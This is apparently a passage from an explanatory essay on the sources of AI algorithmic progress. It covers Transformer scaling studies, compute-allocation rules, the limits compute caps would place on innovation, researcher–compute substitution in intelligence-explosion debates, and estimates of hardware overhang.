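In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped its modern parts for older ones, adjusted the learning rate each time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

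| Modern part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation | Marking them with sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | less than 1.05 |

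The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the separate gains imply. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes (all but AdamW) predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but a Transformer with all four old parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for. Studies that test one change at a time and multiply the results therefore tend to overestimate progress.

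They also compared the modern Transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. For changes they did not test, published estimates give further gains of about 2 times from mixtures of experts, 3 times from better training text and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these four factors gives a total gain of about 76 times, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

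### How one invention can look like steady progress

Most of the missing factor could come from a difference in how fast loss falls as compute grows. Suppose that an old method trained with compute C leaves a loss of 1 ÷ C^(1/4), counting only the loss that a better model could remove, and a new one leaves 1 ÷ C^(1/3). Suppose also that developers switch to the new method at once and then increase their compute tenfold every year.

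| Year | Compute used | Loss with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 million | 100 |

Efficiency, measured by comparing each year's model with the old method, more than doubles every year, even though nobody invents anything after year 0. If the budget had stayed at 1, the new method would never have shown any advantage. Such an improvement is *scale-dependent*, because its compute-equivalent gain changes with the compute used. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods are straight lines with different slopes. An improvement that saves the same share of compute at every scale shifts the line sideways without changing its slope.

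The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Suppose that in year 3 somebody finds a trick that halves the compute needed at every scale. The gain over the new method without the trick is twofold in both year 3 and year 6, so measured progress between those years is zero. The gain over the old method rises from about 25-fold to about 250-fold in the same period. Gundlach and colleagues get the same contrast with real designs. If the experts always save half the compute, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers.

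Both rates are correct, but for a developer who already uses ordinary Transformers, only the comparison with those models measures how much recent inventions have helped. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects to describing the growing advantage over LSTMs as continuing algorithmic progress, since the algorithms might not have changed. The saving is still real in the sense that somebody who had kept using LSTMs would have had to spend that much more.

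### LSTMs against Transformers

To measure the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. They put this floor at 1.9, subtracted it, and fitted a curve to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

- LSTM: 39.7 ÷ C^0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

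Small differences in these exponents lead to large differences in the compute needed. Halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

To reach a removable loss of 3.4 (the level used in the ablations, 3.4 + 1.9 = 5.3), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The rounded formulas above give 7 and 25. The Transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and AdamW and stochastic gradient descent also gave similar slopes. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore made the curve steeper, while the later refinements shifted it a little.

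Even the 29-fold gap seems to go slightly beyond the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per weight, so their largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, but the fitted curve reaches 2.5 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### The rule for dividing up compute

A change in how developers divided compute between network size and training text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind group found that weights and text should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each for the same increase. Developers call this *Chinchilla scaling*, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

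Researchers have traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the experiments and partly to leaving some of the weights out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues worked out what the correction was worth, using DeepMind's formula for the loss. Their equation gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
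| 10²³ | 7.3 |

Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. The table fits that explanation, since an experimenter with 10²⁰ FLOP would have had to notice a difference of 20 per cent to find it.

The equation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but OpenAI itself did not. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 500 billion weights, and the correction would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 11. OpenAI gave GPT-3 only about a third as many weights, so by the same formula it used about three times as much compute as necessary. This agrees with Ho and colleagues, who estimated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time.

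### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable 2023 model. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else, mostly mixtures of experts, multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain, calculated from the unrounded factors, is 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the move to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent.

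The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisation or many small inventions could make up the difference, or the 22,000 could be too high. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at perhaps 20. Over ten years, that is less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles in performance every two years. People who trained small models therefore got much less out of a decade of research than the headline figure suggests, and the largest companies got the most. (This also affects how much a limit on training compute would slow progress.)

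Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their extrapolation over five orders of magnitude was by making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their conference abstract had given a total of 6,930, which they later cut in half. Epoch AI's review adds that the slopes might change at larger scales, which experiments of this size cannot rule out.

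Tuning is another weakness of the comparison. Thousands of people have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on enlarging LSTMs. They set the learning rate separately for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones. Better settings at each size might still give the LSTM a steeper curve and shrink the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent was inherently bad for Transformers, until better settings nearly closed its gap with Adam, the method AdamW is based on.

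The training text also matters. The DeepMind group measured an exponent of 0.154 for its Transformers, well above 0.093, using different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so they could not test whether better text changes the slope, or changes it more for one design than for the other.

Other estimates of the Transformer's gain give some idea of the uncertainty:

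| Estimate | Gain over older designs |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, formula fitted to published models, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 (range 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Sanderson and colleagues, published translation results, around 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, curves extended to the compute of 2017 | 77 |

Ho and colleagues probably got a low figure because their formula gives every design the same slope, so it can barely capture gains that grow with compute. The other two estimates are closer to each other, considering how different their methods were. The evidence that Transformers gained more as compute grew is fairly good, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

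### Which other improvements need scale?

Sanderson and colleagues sorted inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. The dependent group included Transformers, mixtures of experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The independent group included rotation to mark positions and *layer normalisation*, a way of rescaling the numbers in a network. They noticed that the inventions with the largest gains were mostly compute-dependent.

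They tested the classification on two small models, with about 50 million and about 110 million weights, and trained each version for 50,000 steps.

| Change | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotation to mark positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

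FlashAttention moves data around the GPU more efficiently. This cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations.

Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But size also affected the changes that were supposed to be independent of scale. Their combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would help little in a large model, so they would also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction.

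Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. In the larger model, both kinds of attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version. By the paper's definition, their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. The experiment supports the idea that small tests can mislead, but it cannot show how much any of these changes would help at full scale.

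Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixtures of experts give a constant gain of a factor of 2, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought describes two larger studies that found bigger gains, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grew with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, about half of Ho's figure. That may be too high for 2023, because developers only later found better ways to choose the number of experts.

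Some improvements fade as compute grows. Forethought cites a study which found that *data filtering*, the removal of poor text before training, helps when compute is scarce but does harm when compute is plentiful. A large network can apparently learn something even from bad pages. Anyone who tested only small models would overestimate the value of filtering and underestimate that of mixtures of experts.

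### Would an early Transformer have lost?

Sanderson and colleagues write that LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers at small scale, which would have made the Transformer hard to discover on slow computers. Ho and colleagues also say that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scale. Both groups cite Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), a study of sound rather than text.

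Droppo and Elibol, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, trained networks to predict the next tenth of a second of audio from what came before, using 23,000 hours of recorded commands and questions. An LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute to halve its reducible loss, while a Transformer needed 33.7 times as much. The Transformer therefore improved faster with added compute, as it does for text, but the LSTM did better among the smaller models.

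Gundlach and colleagues found no crossover point in their text experiments. Their Transformer was already about eight times more efficient at a removable loss of 3.4, which it reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Their curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP if extended downwards, but that is well below the range they fitted.

The type of data or the details of the experiments may explain the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, although Transformers are thought to be especially good with long texts. But they also adjusted the LSTM's weights using stretches of just 32 tokens, which may have stopped it from learning connections between tokens farther apart.

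The two answers imply different histories. If small Transformers do worse than LSTMs on text as well, anyone who invented the Transformer too early would have seen it do worse and probably dropped it. Slow hardware would then have delayed the discovery until researchers could train models large enough for Transformers to outperform LSTMs.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a researcher could have seen the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM years before 2017. The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet in 2012 did about 10¹² useful operations a second. At that speed, training to a removable loss of 3.4 would have taken about 20 minutes for the Transformer and under three hours for the LSTM.

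That student would have had to do without some later inventions. Using the four older parts lowers compute efficiency by a factor of 1.33, and using stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, which appeared only in 2014, lowers it by another factor of 1.67. If both factors apply in full, the eightfold advantage drops to about 3.5. At equal compute, an advantage of that size would lower the removable loss by only about a tenth, and bad settings could easily have hidden the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found training with stochastic gradient descent noticeably unstable, even with settings that other researchers had recently recommended.

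Still, hardware seems to explain little of the last five years of delay before the Transformer, at least for text. Faster machines made the Transformer's advantage larger and easier to notice, but two gaming cards would probably have been enough to detect it. These gains are all measured in operations, so they leave out how well the Transformer suits GPUs.

### Better text or better models?

Estimates based on test scores tend to show faster progress than those based on loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates with its main method that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, compared with about threefold in the 2024 paper. The review for Epoch AI gives a guess of tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50. It also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent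 inventions cannot easily explain. Its author suspects much of the improvement came from better data.

Training a model on the output of a larger one, called *distillation*, reduces the compute counted for the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early language model trained this way, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. But that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. When estimates of progress include such models, part of the apparent gain comes from compute already used to train the larger ones.

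An experiment published in September 2026 compared data and models directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a representative public recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2, and a public collection of training text. They trained many combinations of recipe and text from scratch, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Loss on different texts is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

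At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest gave a 12.0-fold gain, while switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest gave a 3.7-fold gain. For nanochat, Byrnes also guessed that data contributed more than learning methods, but by a smaller margin.

When the researchers changed text and recipe together, efficiency grew by 57 per cent a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold, which overstates the total, as with the ablations. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each explained 88 per cent of the differences in test scores. But improvements with independent effects on a score can still save less compute together than the product of their separate savings.

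The researchers are cautious about their result because they adjusted mainly the learning rate, and a different choice of recipes or tests could have changed the ratio. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older web pages, perhaps because such material hardly helps with everyday questions. The researchers did not test synthetic text or material written by paid experts, both of which leading companies use heavily.

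Their main reservation is that the factor of 12 might shrink in larger models, because small models have limited capacity and so benefit especially from carefully chosen text. Improvements to models may instead help more at larger scale. Many of them exist to keep long runs on thousands of chips from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern server can finish in about an hour, rarely has those problems.

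## Does cheaper computing also produce the ideas?

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms in many fields seemed to have improved at a similar rate to computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. He found this odd because huge companies develop chips, while algorithms come mostly from small groups of specialists who watch and copy one another.

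One of Hanson's examples was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, or growth of 58 per cent a year, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, or 104 per cent a year. Hanson would count these rates as similar, since the logarithm of the larger factor is only 1.5 times that of the smaller.

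Hanson suspected that hardware was behind both. People may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but need fast machines to find out which ones work. Coulom's tuning of his Go program fits this, since each round would have taken ten weeks on a 1993 workstation. Hanson also suggested that programmers may already know better algorithms whose overhead is too high for small machines, as with Gallager's codes. If hardware does drive both, he argued, governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research, because the algorithms will come anyway, a little later.

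The coincidence is weaker than it looked in 2013. Hanson took most of his examples from a draft of Grace's survey, which probably favours fields where progress was fast. Algorithms for nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's textbook problems hardly improved, although everyone working on them had faster computers too. Some of those problems, such as sorting, already had algorithms close to the theoretical best.

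### Serial and parallel algorithms

Single processors had almost stopped getting faster, while chips that do many calculations at once were still improving quickly. Hanson's theory therefore predicted that parallel algorithms, which split the work among many processors, would keep improving at the old rate, and that serial ones, which work step by step, would improve more slowly.

Parallel algorithms kept improving. Barnett lists 36 innovations behind two leading language models, and nine of them are techniques for large-scale training, mostly ways of spreading one model over many chips. All nine appeared between November 2018 and November 2023. The Transformer also replaced networks that had to process text one token at a time.

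There is less evidence on serial algorithms, and it points the other way. The SAT experiment used only single-processor solvers. On the new server, a solver from 2016 solved twice as many problems as the best one from before 2004. Much of that improvement came after gains in single-processor speed had slowed. The improvement might have been larger with faster processors, and SAT is only one field.

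Even a clear failure of the prediction would not refute Hanson's theory, because people can test a serial algorithm in parallel. A researcher with 200 processors can try a new solver on 200 formulas at once. AI is another way for parallel hardware to help produce serial algorithms. Claude, which runs on highly parallel chips, discovered the new 3SUM algorithm, whose running time is measured in sequential steps.

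### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett took the 36 innovations he studied from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The totals range from 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a way of calculating attention with less memory, to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, for training a model to predict several tokens at once. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year.

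On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for 28 per cent of this growth in compute, and larger budgets account for the rest. This assumes that price-performance improved at its usual rate, by a factor of 1.3 a year, in which case spending on the experiments for each innovation must have grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

The figures also don't show how much compute the ideas required. They leave out failed experiments, so the researchers used more than Barnett could count. But researchers with large clusters tend to run large experiments, and some of them could have reached the same ideas with less compute.

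Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to develop. Eight of these produce mathematically the same results as older methods but more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. A 2021 scheme for combining several ways of splitting a model ran on chips that were together capable of 479,000 trillion FLOP/s, nearly ten times the capacity used for ZeRO.

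Outside AI laboratories, people also find large improvements by thinking about slow code. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a translation program that checked every sentence pair for every possible combination of a French and an English word. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentence pairs, that takes 90 trillion checks. Going through the sentences once and counting only the word pairs that occur takes about 10 million, which makes the program nine million times faster.

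The author also recalls a summer spent simulating chemical reactions. A professor recommended booking time on a supercomputer, but three days of rewriting made the program about a hundred times faster, enough for a laptop to do the job in an hour. Here, as with the Metropolis algorithm, a shortage of computing power led to the improvement. These are dramatic anecdotes about careless code, so they can't show how often new methods come from thought alone.

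### What a cap on experiments would have blocked

Barnett also worked out which of the 36 innovations people could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, and so would a cap on hardware at eight Nvidia H100s. Sorting his list by date shows that a cap on total operations would have mattered much more in recent years:

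| Cap per innovation (FLOP) | Up to 2021 | 2022 and 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 12 of 15 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 8 | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 14 of 15 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 8 | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ | 15 of 15 | 11 of 13 | 3 of 8 | 29 of 36 |

The strictest cap would have allowed most of the early innovations but none from 2024. Later researchers had more compute and no reason to economise, so the table probably exaggerates what a cap would have prevented. Companies also tend to cite their own work, and five of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

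The kind of limit also matters. Testing most of the nine techniques for large-scale training takes many chips but few operations, so a limit of eight H100s would have blocked at least seven of them, while a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed seven.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, as are American export controls on chips. But if the trends he found continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses significant compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress.

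Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on the experiments with small models, expects export controls to have a larger effect. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argues that limits on hardware would make the biggest improvements, which depend on scale, harder to find and test. Barnett's count doesn't capture this because it gives the Transformer no more weight than a minor change.

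But the Transformer, Josephson's main example, was developed on a single server, which every cap in the table would have allowed. A method that is most valuable at large scale can still take little compute to discover. The work behind Chinchilla scaling, by contrast, took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, and all three caps would have blocked it.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder, ideas depend less on hardware. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how strongly a buyer's mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. If the price of compute halves and salaries stay the same, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will use four times (2²) as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much.

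The elasticity also determines what happens if the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed. A standard formula for research effort, giving equal weight to compute K and researchers L, is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ,

where σ is the elasticity. (At elasticities of 0 and 1 it has to be calculated as a limit.)

| Elasticity | Compute's share of the budget after its price halves | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
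|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 67% | 30 times |

When the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and more researchers can always make up for missing compute. When it is below 1, they are *complements*, and adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a limit, though that limit can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, which is an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress about 30 times.

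Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two contradictory estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, depending on how they defined compute.

The estimate of 2.58 measures compute as a number of operations. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. In the table, a price cut raises compute's share of spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

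Whitfill and Wu got the estimate of −0.10 by instead counting how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. If the price of an operation halves but the largest model needs ten times as many operations, one such experiment costs five times as much. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on them, which suggests that researchers and experiments are complements. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

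Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 data points, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

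There are practical reasons to expect some substitution. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, and that careful researchers can catch bugs in advance and stop unpromising runs early. They can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But all the historical data come from a time when compute was growing. Researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing.

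A direct experiment would help answer this question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers compute budgets at random and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They acknowledge that only a few companies could afford to test the results at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

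### General methods or lucky ones?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks researchers keep choosing the wrong approach because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. If computing power per dollar grows 1.3 times a year, the same money buys 2.2 times as much after a three-year project and 14 times as much after a decade. Building in human knowledge usually improves results during the project, then stops helping.

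In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that luck played a part in the same history, because an idea can win by suiting the available chips and software even if other ideas are just as good. In her account, neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, while rule-based AI suited the programming languages of the time. She notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two cores.

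Sutton is largely right about which methods won, but he dismisses human knowledge too quickly. He writes that efforts to build it into Go programs proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. Yet hand-written patterns nearly doubled MoGo's win rate, and Go programs relied on human expertise for another decade. Convolution, which Sutton accepts as part of modern computer vision, also builds in human knowledge about images. And someone still has to invent a method before anyone can add compute to it. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* calls it a misreading of Sutton to conclude that progress comes mostly from adding compute to simple algorithms.

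Hooker overstates her case too when she writes that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with several layers, since LeCun's group trained one on a workstation in 1989. But luck mattered a great deal for a network as large as AlexNet, because chips built for video games brought that result forward by perhaps eight years or more.

The Transformer beat the LSTM partly because it suited the hardware, but it also needed fewer operations. Some of that efficiency may itself come from the luck of suiting the hardware, since people have put more work into tuning Transformers partly because they run so well on GPUs.

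Sutton's argument supports investing in whatever improves most with more compute, while Hooker's supports funding unusual combinations of chips and methods. She estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. She gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have become competitive on chips that suited it.

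The risk may have grown as chip makers design for Transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such chips could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. But ideas also influence hardware, as with Google's TPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) therefore advises researchers to develop algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available.

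### Did researchers look for methods that need scale?

The finding that the largest gains appear only at large scale seems to support Hanson, since more hardware would then make new ideas valuable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which an AI system's ability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, the ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves the ability at 100 until T also rises.

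They also suggest that researchers may instead have found large-scale methods because they were scaling up. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed a thousand times more compute than anyone owned, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

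Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but do not test it, and the historical evidence is mixed. Techniques for spreading training over many chips appeared when models were outgrowing single machines, as their explanation predicts. But researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, long before anyone had a model big enough to need them.

DeepSeek is a partial test, because export controls limited its access to the best chips. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The shortage seems to have led DeepSeek to use computing more efficiently, but the innovations that helped it most work best in large models.

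The NanoGPT speedrun, with its fixed hardware, is closer to the situation Cunningham and colleagues describe. Participants kept finding new ideas without a bigger machine for each run, but several ideas did not carry over to nanochat, a larger model. This would be expected if people mostly find methods that suit the scale they work at.

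## What is hardware overhang, and would a pause create one?

When researchers rediscovered Robert Gallager's codes in the 1990s, ordinary workstations were already fast enough to simulate them. The same could happen with AI on a much larger scale if somebody finds a missing method when there is already enough hardware to run it many times over, a situation called *hardware overhang*. Opponents of a pause in AI development use the term for a different worry, that chips would pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

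### Three meanings of the term

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a prediction by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The researchers expected cheap computers to exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and thought programmers would probably need no more than another two decades to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the software took much longer. By the time it worked, computers would be far more powerful than it needed, and its owners could immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg's blog post about their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

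Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the same situation a "computing overhang" in a 2012 book chapter. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. In the opposite case, the software comes first, and the earliest powerful AI is so expensive to run that it stays rare for a while.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines overhang differently, as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones. Chess had this kind of *efficiency overhang*, since a home computer from 1994 could have played at Kasparov's level with a program from 2016.

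In debates about regulation, "hardware overhang" usually means the stockpile of chips that builds up while a rule stops anyone from using them for large training runs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on such runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang".

A stockpile and an efficiency overhang can exist separately. If training stops for two years and nobody improves the methods, chips pile up but nobody uses them any better. If a company finds a way to run its model with half the arithmetic, it can run twice as many copies without buying a chip. (Reed reports yet another variant, "product overhang", for the years people could spend learning to use existing models better.)

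### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg argued that human-level AI would have more abrupt effects if it arrived late than if it arrived early. If hardware is the last obstacle, somebody builds the first such AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. That leaves little hardware for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does.

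Now suppose the software is ready 20 years after the hardware. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the money that would have paid for hardware to run one copy at the start of those 20 years will pay for enough to run about 190 copies by the end.

Sandberg thought the software might well be the harder part. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected the work has to happen in sequence, because researchers must see the results of one experiment before planning the next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten. He mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement as a possible precaution, but doubted anyone would want to do it.

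The argument is weaker now than it was in 2010. Its premise is that the hardware for running an AI is the limit, but today's models take far more compute to train than to run. A company that trains a model on the largest cluster it can afford still has the cluster when training ends, and can run many copies of the model on it. So even an early AI that was limited by hardware would come with a hardware overhang.

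### Counting the copies

Two rules of thumb give the size of this overhang. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so a model with N weights that learns from D tokens takes 6 × N × D. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND ÷ T operations a second. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or 2N operations. The cluster could therefore generate

(6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T tokens a second.

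The number of weights cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small model on a small cluster as for a huge model on a huge cluster. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, its cluster can generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, which is many times faster than people talk, the cluster can run about 116,000 copies. Within 30 days, they would generate as many tokens as the model was trained on.

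That figure is a best case, because it assumes the chips do as much useful arithmetic when they generate text as when they train. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* (2026) explains why they usually do less. A chip writes a reply one token at a time, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it reads from memory. Copies running side by side can share each read of the weights, but not of the stored keys and values, because each copy is working on a different text.

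To see how much this matters, take a model of GPT-3's size. Training it on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 2,700 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, running at 30 per cent of their peak. Suppose each copy then keeps 78,000 tokens in memory. With GPT-3's original attention, a copy must read 368 GB for every token it writes, and the chips can read fast enough for only about 1,200 copies. Multi-query attention divides the stored data by 96, which allows about 110,000. The ideal figure can therefore be nearly right or a hundred times too high, depending on one design choice. (Both estimates assume that memory runs at full speed, which it rarely does.)

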